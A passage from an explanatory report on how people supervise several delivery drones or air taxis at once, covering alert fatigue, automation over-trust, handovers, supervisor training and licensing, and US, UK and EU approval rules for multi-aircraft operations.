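False alarms have a similar effect over a longer period. Suppose each drone produces one false alarm every ten hours and one real fault every thousand. A supervisor of ten drones then gets a false alarm every hour and a real alert every hundred hours, so about 99 alerts in 100 are false. Making the alert more sensitive might catch a few more faults, but it would also produce more false alarms, giving the supervisor even more reason to ignore it.

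### How attention fails between alerts

Attention to rare events fades quickly. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. When attention fades in a control room, supervisors respond more slowly late in a quiet watch or miss changes that raise no alert. The weather report that Wing's pilots missed was one such change, though they had been working for less than an hour.

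Over-trust instead develops when automation is reliable, because a supervisor who has seen it handle a thousand flights correctly has little reason to check the next one. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engines. Some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes partway through. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of the automation's errors than people who had left it running throughout.

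A company could copy this by having supervisors occasionally check one drone's route and battery reserve by hand before looking at the software's answer. Without such checks, over-trust is very hard to detect, because a supervisor who checks nothing gets the same results as a careful one until the automation makes a mistake without raising an alert.

Fixation on one aircraft is easier to spot, because alerts from the others go unanswered. When Porat and colleagues gave one person video feeds from four drones, some looked at three or fewer and neglected the rest. Display designers can accidentally cause the same problem. An early version of FleetScape, built by Xu and colleagues, automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, which pilots said disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. The team replaced this with a gentler movement. FleetScape also lets a pilot fly only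 one drone by hand at a time, while the others carry on, return home or hold their position. A control room could also show a colleague any alert that goes unanswered for a minute.

### Which commands the supervisor has

In Wisk's simulated operations centre, maintenance staff validate a flight before the supervisor accepts it. Air traffic control then gives a spoken release, and the supervisor clicks "liftoff" and "execute", according to Wisk's *From Autonomy Lab to Fleet Operations*. Requiring two clicks reduces the risk of starting a flight by accident, but it does less to stop a supervisor from sending the right command to the wrong aircraft. The second button should therefore show which aircraft it will launch.

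Commands that apply to several aircraft at once save the most time. NASA and Uber designed a control station for one person supervising nine food-delivery drones. In *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, Smith, Sadler and colleagues used slides to take ten experienced pilots through the design. The hardest scenario combined a battery failure on one drone with a sudden airspace closure affecting four others, and eight of the ten pilots said it needed immediate action. The design allowed an operator to reroute a drone, recall it or move a point on its route. The pilots also wanted to be able to order a hover or an emergency landing, and to carry out all the remedies at once. Their estimates of how many drones one person could manage ranged from 5 to 20 and averaged 13, but they had gone through the slides at a relaxed pace and had not controlled any drones.

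The supervisor also has to know whether a command reached the aircraft. Langley's software resends each command up to four times, every quarter of a second, until the aircraft acknowledges it. If the aircraft still hasn't acknowledged it, the screen should show that.

For many decisions, the software can propose an action for the supervisor to approve or reject. Under management by consent, the software acts only after the supervisor approves, while under management by exception it acts after a set time unless the supervisor overrules it. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. They also cite a study in which software that revised its plans too often raised workload and worsened results.

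Those findings support requiring the supervisor's consent for decisions that can wait, but this is dangerous if an aircraft needs an answer and nobody gives one. The right choice depends on what happens if the supervisor doesn't respond. Take-off should require consent, because an aircraft that stays on the ground is safe. A landing forced by a low battery should go ahead unless someone overrules it.

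The time a supervisor has to overrule the software also has to match their workload. In the earlier queueing example, a supervisor with ten aircraft takes more than 30 seconds to get to about 28% of exceptions. If the software acted after 30 seconds, it would carry out that share of its proposals before anyone had looked at them. The company should test such actions as if they were fully automatic.

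Supervisors' preferences are an uncertain guide to what to automate. Zhang and colleagues asked ten people with drone experience to watch videos of 6 and 12 drones delivering packages and rate who should do each part of the job, from 0 (only a person) to 100 (only automation). Ratings averaged 84 for departure and cruise, 84 for the return flight, and 66 for the delivery. The delivery rating was not clearly different from neutral. Participants who trusted the automation more wanted it to do more in all three of these phases. Their workload made no clear difference to the ratings.

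The result is tentative because the analysis treated each person's two sets of ratings as coming from two people. If it holds, supervisors who can choose will hand over work because they trust the software, even when they have time to do it themselves. That is a reason for the company to decide which tasks stay with a person.

### Who takes over an aircraft in trouble

The simplest arrangement gives each supervisor a fixed group of aircraft. The main alternative is a shared pool (an m:N operation), in which whichever supervisor is free takes the next exception. In the same queueing example, three supervisors who pooled their thirty aircraft would cut the average wait from one minute to about five seconds, because all three are rarely busy at once.

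Pooling loses its advantage if supervisors take too long to understand aircraft they have not been following. With fixed groups, the average exception takes three minutes, one of waiting and two of work. The pool takes just as long if supervisors need an extra 42 seconds to understand each exception, and about three and a half minutes if they need an extra minute. Pooling also doesn't help when one storm affects all thirty aircraft, because there are still ten for each supervisor.

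Working together has other drawbacks. In another simulation by Porat and colleagues, teams shared several drones and reported vehicles entering and leaving a building. For comparison, one person worked alone with extra tools for steering the cameras.

| Measure | Three people, three drones | One person, three drones, extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles missed on entry | 1% | 3% |
| Vehicles missed on exit | 1% | 3% |
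| Same vehicle reported more than once | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the work to settle down | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The team missed less but duplicated more. In a delivery control room, a duplicate could mean two supervisors sending different orders to the same drone. A pool therefore needs a clear way to claim an aircraft, such as a name beside it on every screen, and software that accepts commands only from the person who claimed it. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) describes a desktop simulation built to study how the work grows more complex when several people coordinate several remotely piloted aircraft. One of its task loads was two aircraft. Langley's multi-operator simulation cannot show how well pooling works, because each person kept their own drone throughout.

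A company can also keep a specialist free for emergencies. Suppose one exception in fifty is an emergency that takes 15 minutes. Thirty aircraft then produce an emergency every 100 minutes, and the specialist is busy 15% of the time. About one emergency in seven would begin while the specialist was still handling another, so the company needs a second person to call on. The specialist would also spend most of the watch waiting, then take over a flight they had not been following.

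In most emergencies, Boeing's approach seems better: the supervisor keeps the aircraft in trouble and a colleague takes the others. The colleague needs little briefing on healthy aircraft, and the supervisor already knows something about the failing one. A specialist makes sense for a task that needs special skills, such as talking a frightened passenger through an evacuation. Aptima lists take-off, landing, mechanical failure and crowded airspace as times when supervisors may need to hand aircraft over.

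Supervisors need spare capacity to take over a colleague's aircraft. If three supervisors have ten aircraft each and one has an emergency with a single aircraft, the other two must take over the remaining nine, leaving them with 14 and 15. The company should therefore test its supervisors with 15 aircraft before it assigns them ten. The FAA's proposed Part 108 appears to require something similar. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that, under the proposal, companies could not assign a flight coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions.

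### Ten drones, bad weather and a lost link

The following procedure shows how these choices could work together. One supervisor is overseeing ten delivery drones in flight. A colleague at the next desk can take on more work, and an employee is on duty at the base. The drones avoid other traffic automatically and store a list of safe landing sites. The times are illustrative, and a company would replace them with times from its own trials.

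1. **0 seconds.** The wind at the base rises above the limit. The software stops all take-offs without asking and raises one alert for the whole fleet.
2. **20 seconds.** The supervisor acknowledges the alert and checks a second weather source. The software works out that eight drones have enough battery to return against the wind, and proposes nearer landing sites for the other two.
3. **45 seconds.** The supervisor approves the whole plan with one command. Nine drones acknowledge it. Drone 7, one of the eight that should return, does not.
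4. **47 seconds.** The software has resent the command without success. It raises a lost-link alert giving drone 7's last position, direction and battery level.
5. **1 minute.** The supervisor asks the colleague to deal with drone 7. The colleague says "I have drone 7", and their name appears beside it on both screens. The supervisor keeps the other nine.
6. **1 minute 15 seconds.** Drone 7 has tried to reconnect for 30 seconds. It now follows a stored route to the base, or lands at the nearest safe site if its battery is draining too fast.
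7. **Next few minutes.** The colleague warns air traffic control if the drone could enter controlled airspace, and sends the base employee to look for it if it does not arrive. The supervisor watches the nine drones land, those with the least battery first.
8. **Afterwards.** The supervisor closes the event when staff have accounted for all ten drones. A manager restarts the service only after checking both the weather and the cause of the lost link, which might affect other drones.

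This procedure reverses Boeing's division of work because nobody can send drone 7 a command. Dealing with it means making phone calls and organising a search, which the colleague can do without having followed the flight. The nine other drones may still need orders, so they stay with the person who has been following them. Drone 7 also has to behave the same way whether or not it received the recall, so that the colleague can predict its route and the software can keep the other drones clear of it.

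If the supervisor does not respond, the automation has to do the following:

- keep all take-offs stopped;
- send the fleet alert to the colleague and the manager after 30 seconds;
- carry out the recall by itself if nobody has approved or changed the plan after one minute;
- land any drone that can no longer reach the base, without waiting for approval;
- keep the service closed until a person reopens it.

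The pilots in Smith and colleagues' study supported this principle. Most wanted the automation to propose options and to carry them out if the person could not, such as after a medical emergency.

The one-minute limit matters because wind can make a late recall add far more time to the return flight than the delay itself. A drone like Wing's cruises at 51 knots. With a 25-knot wind behind it, it covers the ground at 76 knots on the way out but only 26 knots on the way back, so each extra minute outbound adds almost three minutes to the return flight. An unnecessary recall caused by a faulty wind sensor would only make some deliveries late.

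### Changing shifts, breaks and hours

An air-taxi company can avoid most handovers at the end of a shift. Its flights are short, so a supervisor who accepts no new ones in the last half-hour will normally have none left when the shift ends. The next supervisor can begin accepting flights during that time, which requires the two shifts to overlap by half an hour.

A busy delivery service may need to hand over drones in flight. The incoming supervisor should first watch alongside the outgoing one. Porat and colleagues' team of three took 13 minutes to settle into their work, which suggests that a two-minute briefing would be too short. The outgoing supervisor should then go through:

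- every drone with a fault or an unusual instruction;
- alerts that someone has silenced;
- the weather forecast and expected airspace closures;
- anything a colleague or controller is waiting for.

The incoming supervisor repeats the important points and says aloud that they accept the fleet, and the software records the time. Until then, the outgoing supervisor remains in charge, and should not hand over during an emergency unless they are unfit to continue.

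There are still few published rules on supervisors' hours. Section 108.330 of the FAA's proposed Part 108 covers duty and rest, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. NAAA, the trade association for US agricultural aviation, says the proposal would limit duty to 50 hours a week, among other restrictions. The final rule may change that limit. ICAO's new standards for international flights also cover flight time and duty periods, according to Unmanned Airspace.

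A weekly limit controls accumulated tiredness but does little to maintain attention during a single watch. A fifty-hour limit would allow five ten-hour days, but Mackworth's participants began missing signals within half an hour. Air traffic control is a better comparison than airline flying. UK rules have long required controllers to take breaks totalling half an hour after no more than two hours of duty.

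Two hours at the screen may be too long for a supervisor with little to do. Sessions lasted an hour in the Wing trial, 40 minutes in Langley's simulation and seven minutes in FleetScape, so none shows how people perform after two hours. Until a company has tested longer watches, a sensible limit is an hour at the screen, followed by a break or different work. Night shifts may need shorter watches, because people are sleepier and there are fewer flights to keep them alert.

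Breaks increase the number of supervisors a company needs. Thirty aircraft at 1:10 require three supervisors at their screens. To maintain that, the company needs almost four people on duty if each takes half an hour off after every two hours of work, and four or five if each takes half an hour off after every hour. If a colleague takes over the absent supervisor's aircraft during a break, that colleague oversees twenty aircraft, so the company should have tested 1:20 and gained approval for it.

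## Training and licensing supervisors

If supervisors take longer breaks, a company needs more of them, and it has to train each one before their first watch. Airlines recruit pilots who already hold a licence from a national authority, but the rules for supervisors are still unsettled. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would leave their training to the operator, while the Law Commission wants anyone who supervises a passenger flight to hold a licence.

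### What the job requires and how to test it

EU Regulation 2019/947, which the UK kept, lists the abilities that remote pilots need in the "specific" category. They must be able to:

- follow normal, contingency and emergency procedures;
- communicate with controllers and other airspace users;
- manage the flight path and the automation;
- lead, work in a team and manage themselves;
- solve problems and make decisions;
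- maintain situation awareness;
- manage their workload;
- coordinate with others or hand over.

The list suits supervisors well because very little of it is about handling an aircraft. But it includes neither a test nor the number of aircraft one person can oversee, so a company or regulator has to supply both.

A written exam can cover airspace and weather, as long as candidates have to make decisions instead of reciting definitions. Suppose a drone is six nautical miles from base with 12 minutes of battery left. It cruises at 51 knots and faces a 25-knot headwind on the way home. The return flight would take seven minutes in still air but will take almost 14 against the wind, so the candidate has to pick a nearer landing site.

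Supervisors need to notice a problem and act on it promptly, as well as know the correct response. Most of Wing's pilots were slow to notice or act on the report of high winds in their first simulated shift, though they presumably knew that high winds called for a pause. An examiner can test whether a supervisor notices such a change only in a simulator, by changing the weather without an alert and timing the response.

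Supervisors also need an accurate idea of what the automation can and cannot do. The examiner can freeze the simulation, ask the candidate what one aircraft would do if its command link failed at that moment, and then resume the simulation with the link failed. The examiner can also have the software propose something wrong, such as a closed landing site. If two proposals out of ten are wrong, a candidate who accepts everything still gets 80%, so the examiner should score the wrong proposals separately.

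Freezing the simulation also works for testing how well a candidate monitors several aircraft. The most useful questions are about the aircraft the candidate has not dealt with for a while, since a busy supervisor loses track of those.

To test how a candidate prioritises, the examiner can stage two exceptions a few seconds apart and give the less urgent one the more prominent alert. The examiner should set a deadline for each beforehand and check that the candidate meets both, because marking against a fixed order would penalise someone who quickly cleared a trivial problem first and still had time for the serious one.

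Radio exercises need a live person to play the controller. That person can call one aircraft while the candidate is busy with another that has a similar call sign, then check that the candidate replies for the right aircraft. Wing's supervisors do hardly any radio work, so they could skip these exercises.

An examiner can best assess a handover by asking the incoming supervisor afterwards about each aircraft's faults, instructions and battery reserve. Examiners should also give candidates a handover that omits something important, to see whether they ask about it.

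### What the rules require now

Most US drone pilots qualify under Part 107, the rules for small drones. They must be at least 16, understand English and pass an FAA multiple-choice test on subjects including airspace, weather, radio procedures, emergencies and decision-making. They don't have to take a flight test. Part 107 also bars a remote pilot from flying more than one drone at a time without a waiver, so there is no reason for the test to cover flying several at once.

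Part 108 would replace the certificate with company training and experience. Pilot Institute, a training company, says a flight coordinator (the supervisor) would need five hours of experience operating the make and model of drone under the supervision of a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor. The final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, according to AVweb, so these requirements may change.

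ICAO's remote pilot licence, which took effect in November 2022, is much closer to an ordinary pilot's licence. Applicants must be at least 18 and take a knowledge exam and a skill test. ICAO designed it for international flights under instrument rules, so countries can use other qualifications for domestic deliveries.

In the EU's specific category, remote pilots must normally be at least 16, though a country may lower the minimum to 14. The authorisation for each operation sets the training and tests they need. The UK has a similar system. Its basic certificate requires a theory exam and a practical flight test but covers only flights within the pilot's sight. The Civil Aviation Authority has been adding graded certificates, with the upper levels for flights beyond visual line of sight.

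In recommendation 11, the Law Commission says remote pilots of air taxis should need a licence. Pilots of crewed commercial flights already need one, and the Commission wants uncrewed flights to be equally safe. It leaves the detailed requirements to the CAA, which would start from the licences for pilots of crewed vertical take-off aircraft. Operators would also have to use only suitably qualified and trained staff.

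| Qualification | Knowledge | Practical skill | Medical standard | Vetting | Staying current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 certificate | 60-question FAA test, pass mark 70% | No test | No medical certificate, but no flying with a condition that makes it unsafe | Federal security check | Online training every two years |
| Proposed Part 108 flight coordinator | Operator's training | Five supervised hours on the model | Operator responsible for fitness for duty | Federal security check, up to level 3 | Five hours on the model in 12 months |
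| ICAO remote pilot licence | Exam | Skill test | Class 3, as for air traffic controllers | Left to each country | Left to each country |
| UK and EU specific category | Set for each operation | Set for each operation | Must be fit for duty; anything more set for each operation | No general check | Set for each operation |
| Law Commission's air-taxi licence | Left to the CAA | Left to the CAA | No work when unfit, and an alcohol limit | Not part of the recommendation | Left to the CAA |

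ICAO's medical standard fits the job best because a supervisor, like an air traffic controller, needs to see a screen and hear a radio but does not have to cope with altitude. A supervisor who collapses is also less dangerous than a lone pilot who does, provided a colleague can take over the aircraft. The standard should reflect the equipment. A display that marks faults only in red would require supervisors with good colour vision, though redesigning the display would be fairer.

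A medically fit supervisor can still be too tired to work safely, and the Law Commission's ban on working when unfit would cover fatigue. Part 108 would limit the working day to 14 hours and require ten hours of continuous rest beforehand, according to NBAA (2025), the trade association for US business aviation. NBAA wants each operator to set its own limits, subject to FAA acceptance, because operators' missions differ. They do differ, but a company that is short of supervisors is badly placed to decide how long they can safely work.

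The proposed Part 108 is strictest on vetting. According to the FAA, the Transportation Security Administration could check flight coordinators and operations supervisors against a watchlist, check their immigration status and use their fingerprints to search for criminal records. NBAA objects that the checks would extend to shop staff who pick the items for a drone order. Vetting supervisors makes sense because a malicious one could do a lot of damage with dozens of aircraft. But the proposal would leave it to employers, not the federal government, to assess whether supervisors are competent.

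### Why five hours of experience is not enough

The FAA asked for comments on the five-hour requirement. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), which represents 39 unions in the AFL-CIO federation, responded in October 2025 with *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight" Commercial Drones*. TTD calls five hours too low and points out that airline and charter pilots need at least 25 hours of paying flights with a check pilot. It also objects to counting training time towards the five hours. It argues that training never fully reproduces real operations, so new supervisors should get their first experience on real flights.

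More training hours would help with routine work, but much less with emergencies. Suppose a drone has one real fault in every thousand hours of flight and a trainee watches ten drones at a time. In five hours the trainee sees 50 hours of flight and has a 5% chance of encountering a fault. In 25 hours the chance rises to 22%, so more than three-quarters of trainees would still qualify without having dealt with one.

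A simulator can stage more faults in an afternoon than a trainee would see in years of live flights. Live operations are better for learning what a normal shift is like, how colleagues talk and how slowly time passes when little is happening. A good course would include both, and would require trainees to handle a set number of exceptions as well as complete a set number of hours.

The yearly requirement has the same weakness. A flight coordinator could work one five-hour shift in January, return in November and still count as current, but might not remember the lost-link procedure. TTD calls for something like airline line checks, in which an examiner observes a pilot on an ordinary flight. These would catch bad habits such as dismissing alerts without reading them, but would rarely include an emergency.

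At a new company, the first coordinators might learn from a manager who has no FAA certificate and no background in aviation. NBAA generally wants lighter rules, but it asks the FAA to require key managers to have some relevant aviation experience and knowledge. That request deserves more attention, because a company that trains its staff badly will probably also test them badly.

### The dispute over pilot certificates

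TTD wants supervisors to have training and certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's. The FAA reasons that a pilot's traditional duties of avoiding other aircraft by sight, talking to controllers and monitoring instruments depend on controlling the aircraft from the flight deck. TTD replies that many of these duties remain at least partly with the person on the ground. It endorsed the separate comments of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), and the two unions share several criticisms of the training rules.

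The unions' reply is strongest for flights that Part 108 would not cover. A Wisk supervisor will talk to air traffic controllers, monitor each aircraft and decide where it lands, which is a good part of an airline captain's job. Wing's supervisors do much less of that job.

NBAA accepts the FAA's view that the design of the drones and the rules for operating them reduce the need for certificates. It considers the proposed training reasonable for people with aviation tasks, but objects that people who load packages would also have to study subjects such as airspace classes and the effects of weather. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the drone industry's trade body AUVSI supports making the operator responsible and matching the training to the mission.

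Pilot unions gain if the work goes to certified pilots, and operators gain if they can hire from a wider and cheaper pool. NBAA's position is a little harder to attribute to self-interest, because many of its members have flown crewed aircraft for decades and would share airspace with these drones. Pilots' groups also have wider objections. Daleo, in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, reported that ALPA and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association feared a greater risk to crewed aircraft.

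The best argument for giving supervisors pilot training is that it builds judgement. Someone who has turned back from bad weather in a small aeroplane has learned to make an unwelcome decision early, with incomplete information and passengers who would prefer to continue, and an air-taxi supervisor needs the same habit. Pilots also learn how air traffic controllers work and what they are likely to ask for next.

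Pilots spend most of their training on skills other than supervision. A US commercial certificate for aeroplanes normally takes 250 hours of flight time, nearly all of it spent handling or learning to handle one aircraft, a skill Wisk's supervisors will never use. Flying one aircraft also gives no practice in leaving it alone to deal with another.

The trials so far offer only limited support for the unions' position. The pilots who struggled with other traffic in Oregon State's wildfire simulation were all certified, so a certificate does not make someone good at supervising several aircraft. People without certificates might have done worse, but none of the trials from Wing, Oregon State or NASA compared the two groups. Researchers could do so inexpensively by giving pilots and non-pilots the same course and the same simulated emergencies, then having someone who doesn't know which participants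 are pilots mark the results.

Regulators have options between requiring a full pilot's certificate and requiring none. An FAA advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency update its knowledge and testing requirements for pilots seeking a BVLOS rating, according to Drone Pilot Ground School (2026). Part 108 would drop the individual certificate. Canada, by contrast, created new pilot and operator certifications for BVLOS flights, due to take effect on 4 November 2025, as Furchtgott-Roth noted in her comment on the US proposal. TTD also suggests a licensing framework based on the complexity of the operation, which is more flexible than its demand for equivalence with commercial pilots.

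The certificate's most valuable feature for this job is the independent examiner. The operator knows its own software best and should do the teaching, but it also needs to fill supervisor jobs, which gives it a reason to pass weak candidates. For delivery drones, having an outside examiner give a short test on the company's own simulator would address most of the unions' reasonable concerns without requiring anyone to learn to fly. For air taxis, where four passengers depend on the supervisor's decisions, the Law Commission is right to want a licence.

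### No rating for several aircraft

As of early December 2026, no aviation authority appears to have a rating specifically for supervising several aircraft. ICAO's remote pilot licence specifies the kind of aircraft its holder may fly, but not how many at once. The US research project A26, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, has not led to such a rating. Under Part 108, the FAA would assess proposals to fly multiple drones case by case, much as the CAA would in the UK.

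The company holds the approval for a given number of aircraft per supervisor, although whether that number is manageable depends on the individual. A company approved for 1:3 could assign three aircraft to a new recruit on their first day, unless its authorisation ruled this out. Under Part 108's reported ban on overloading a supervisor, the company would still have to work out how many aircraft are too many for each person.

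The Law Commission's recommendation has a related gap. Air-taxi licences would follow the classes and ratings for crewed vertical take-off aircraft "so far as appropriate". Those ratings are for a pilot on board one aircraft, so they don't cover supervising three. They also include hand-flying skills, such as managing the change from hovering to wing-borne flight, which a Wisk aircraft does by itself. The CAA would have to remove much of the handling from the ratings and add supervision.

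A simple solution is to endorse each licence with the system and the number of aircraft the supervisor may oversee, such as "Wisk Generation 6, up to three aircraft". Supervisors would start with one aircraft and pass a check before each increase. They should also pass a new check after a major change to the display or the automation, because a supervisor who knows the old software may wrongly predict how the new software will behave.

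### An illustrative check for a 1:3 supervisor

The following check is an illustration, not any authority's standard. The candidate supervises three simulated air taxis for 90 minutes, with a trained person playing the controller. For the first 40 minutes the flights are routine, apart from one change in the weather that raises no alert, so the candidate's attention has time to fade. An outside examiner picks the timing and details from a large set, so candidates cannot learn the script from one another.

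| Event | To pass, the candidate must |
|---|---|
| Cloud at the destination drops below the limit, with no alert | Notice within two minutes and hold the next departure |
| The software proposes a closed landing site | Reject it and choose an open one within one minute |
| One aircraft needs a new landing site within two minutes, while another has a louder alert that can wait ten | Meet both deadlines |
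| The controller calls one aircraft during work on another | Answer or ask the controller to stand by within 15 seconds, then reply for the right aircraft |
| One aircraft loses its command link | Tell the controller within one minute and correctly describe the route it will follow |
| The vertiport closes with all three aircraft on their way to it | Send each one to a suitable site within five minutes, with no two competing for a pad |
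| The shift ends | Hand over so that the incoming supervisor can describe the state of all three aircraft |

The candidate must pass all seven. Sending a command to the wrong aircraft is an immediate failure, even if the candidate corrects it, because on a real flight the correction might come too late. A company should base the time limits on its own aircraft. Allowing five minutes to divert three air taxis, for example, is reasonable only if each has enough battery to wait that long.

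Three aircraft may not be enough for the test, because a supervisor may have to take on a fourth when a colleague has an emergency. The company should repeat the vertiport closure scenario with four. It should also run the whole test at the candidate's normal desk, with the same screens and alerts, because a supervisor who copes with an uncluttered training display may struggle with the real one.

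Passing the check once is weaker evidence of competence than it looks. If the events are independent, a supervisor who mishandles one serious event in five still has a 21% chance of getting through all seven. One who mishandles only one in a hundred passes 93% of the time, so the check does separate good supervisors from bad ones, but not reliably enough for a single pass to qualify someone for a whole career. A second check with different events would cut the poor supervisor's chance of passing both to about 4%. Repeating the check every six months would give that protection within the first year, and would also catch people whose skills had faded because they had no serious events to handle.

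## Getting approval for one person to oversee several aircraft

Even after a supervisor passes such a check, their employer needs permission to assign them more than one aircraft. In the United States, the type of permission depends on what the company flies and whether customers pay for the service. In the UK and the EU, the number of aircraft is one of the terms of a wider authorisation. In all these systems, the company proposes a number and the regulator decides whether the evidence supports it.

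### Waiving the US one-drone rule

Section 107.35 of the US regulations bars one person from flying several small drones at once. The FAA can waive this rule for a company that shows the flights would still be safe. Drone light shows depend on this waiver and can put hundreds of drones in the air under one pilot. The drones follow a choreographed routine for a few minutes above a closed area, in full view of the crew, so the shows offer little guidance on how many delivery drones one person could oversee.

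The conditions in Wing's waivers vary with the type of flying. From 28 May to 31 August 2025, the FAA allowed one Wing pilot to fly up to 50 drones, on terms that would suit a light show. Only people taking part could enter the area, and the drones had to stay below 200 feet unless Wing had filed a notice to other pilots. Before operations, the pilot had to send the drones to preset waypoints and hold them there until someone confirmed their positions by eye.

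The current waiver runs from 2 September 2025 to 30 September 2029. The FAA doubled the number of drones one pilot may oversee to 100 and no longer requires a closed area. The drones may briefly cross over people and vehicles, but not over open-air crowds, and the pilot can be anywhere in the continental United States. Wing must post enough observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone. The waiver does not allow one person to oversee 100 paid deliveries across a city, because flights beyond the pilot's sight may not carry other people's goods for pay.

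An FAA waiver allows Zipline to fly up to 10 drones per pilot from 19 November 2025 to 2 July 2027. The FAA requires a closed area, observers and a pilot who is inside the operational area, and it bars Zipline from carrying anything for pay under the waiver. Zipline must stop flying if an outside aircraft enters the area or a drone loses its GPS signal.

Each waiver covers the drones, crew and procedures in the company's application, and a company that wants to test ten drones has no reason to prove it could manage a hundred. The tenfold difference therefore does not show that Wing's drones are ten times easier to supervise. Both waivers also rely heavily on the aircraft. A failure on one drone must not affect the others, and each drone needs an independent system that brings it down safely inside the area if the command system fails.

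Both waivers require companies to follow the ordinary small-drone rules when training pilots in flight, so a trainee may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it within sight. A new pilot therefore cannot practise with several real drones before supervising them under the waiver, so the company needs a good simulator.

In April 2026 the FAA explained how it would use a newer waiver power under section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026), this power lets the agency waive any regulation, and applicants do not have to show that the public would benefit, which an exemption requires. They still have to show that the flights would not reduce safety or would be as safe as the rule intends. An operation can qualify simply because it is unprecedented, which is true of many plans for one person to oversee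 a large fleet.

### Approving a paid delivery service

A US delivery company needs a longer set of approvals. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026) describes the ones behind Wing's Houston plan:

- an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for on-demand flights;
- an exemption under section 44807 of US transport law, which lets Wing carry other people's goods for pay beyond visual line of sight;
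- a waiver of the rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft;
- operations specifications, which list where and how the company may fly.

The FAA treats the last of these as the final approval that makes the flights possible. A company with permission for one city must therefore apply again for the next, which lets the FAA reconsider how many drones each supervisor oversees.

An exemption for UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, shows what evidence the FAA asks for. In March 2023 the company applied to move its pilots from the delivery sites to an operations centre in Kentucky, where they would supervise flights in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. On some routes it also wanted to replace human observers with a ground radar. The FAA asked for a risk assessment and the radar test results in June, received them in July and granted the exemption on 6 September (FAA,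 2023).

UPS had tested the radar in stages. It first checked whether the radar could detect and track aircraft accurately, then whether it worked with the pilot's display and procedures. The second stage led to changes, such as no longer having a separate person watch the radar. The last stage tested whether pilots could avoid other aircraft with their four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency landing. A yellow symbol and a spoken "caution" meant that an aircraft was near, and a red symbol and a spoken "warning" meant that the pilot had to act.

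Despite these tests and more than 10,000 earlier flights, UPS planned to start with one aircraft per pilot. This was sensible because it was already changing where the pilots sat and how they detected traffic. If it had also raised the number of aircraft per pilot, nobody could have told which change had caused a slow response.

Amazon also had to convince the FAA before it could fly without observers. It supplied information on the system's design, operation and maintenance and flew in front of inspectors, according to FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval*. Evidence like this shows that the aircraft can avoid traffic, but not how many one person can supervise.

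Heavier drones need an exemption too. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) allows Hylio, a Texas maker of crop-spraying drones, to have one pilot fly three drones of over 55 pounds each without an observer. The pilot has to keep all three in sight but may fly at night, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024). The association called the decision precedent-setting and "the new normal". The number of drones per pilot that one company justified for its own aircraft can soon become what the whole industry expects.

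### Permits and certificates under Part 108

Part 108, still a proposal as of 3 December 2026, would replace much of this case-by-case system for drones. The FAA would issue permits for smaller, lower-risk operations and certificates for larger ones. A package-delivery permit would cover up to 100 active drones. Companies with a certificate could operate more, but they would need a safety management system and face closer FAA oversight.

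The limit of 100 drones applies to a company's whole fleet, so a company with 100 could have ten supervisors on duty or only one. The main safeguard would be the proposed ban on overloading flight coordinators, which an inspector cannot enforce just by counting drones. The FAA would need to see how the company decided how many drones each coordinator could oversee, and what happened when it tested that number in an emergency.

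The proposal would also let manufacturers declare that their drones meet accepted standards, instead of the FAA certifying each design. One company could then build the drone, another write the supervision software and a third hire the supervisors. Someone still has to test all three together with the intended number of drones per supervisor, and the operator is the obvious choice because it decides how many drones each person supervises.

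### The risk assessment in the UK and EU

UK and EU regulators usually base authorisations in the "specific" category on a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The CAA introduced a UK version in April 2025. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company describes the aircraft, the route, the crew and the procedures.
2. It scores the risk to people on the ground from the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures that reduce the harm from a crash can lower the score.
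3. It scores the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft in that airspace.
4. The two scores together give a level from I to VI.
5. The level determines how strong the evidence must be on matters such as design, maintenance, crew training, emergency procedures and the supervisor's display.

The basic scores describe a single flight. If a company goes from one drone per supervisor to twenty, the level can stay the same, because each drone is still the same size and flies over the same people. The effect of the ratio has to be assessed in the fifth step, from the evidence on crew and display, and a regulator that looked mainly at the level could miss it.

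The CAA writes any limit on the number of aircraft into the operational authorisation. The Law Commission also points to CAA policy on "atypical" airspace, which makes it easier to assess the risk of collision where crewed aircraft are unlikely to fly. Such airspace suits a company's first flights with several aircraft per person, because less traffic means fewer exceptions. In the EU, a company can earn a light UAS operator certificate, which lets it approve some of its own operations. Authorities should say clearly whether that includes raising the supervision ratio, because a company approving its own increase has an interest in the result.

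### Approved, tested and routinely used numbers

The approved number is the maximum a legal document allows, usually with conditions and an expiry date. The tested number is how many aircraft each person supervised in a trial. The number in routine use is how many aircraft a supervisor has in the air on an ordinary day, which may be much lower than either.

Airworthiness criteria set out what a company must show to get its design certified. They do not permit any flights, even when they mention a number of aircraft per pilot. In its criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 drone, the FAA (2022) described a plan for up to 20 aircraft per pilot. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird contains the same figure.

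| Company | Aircraft per person | Status | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
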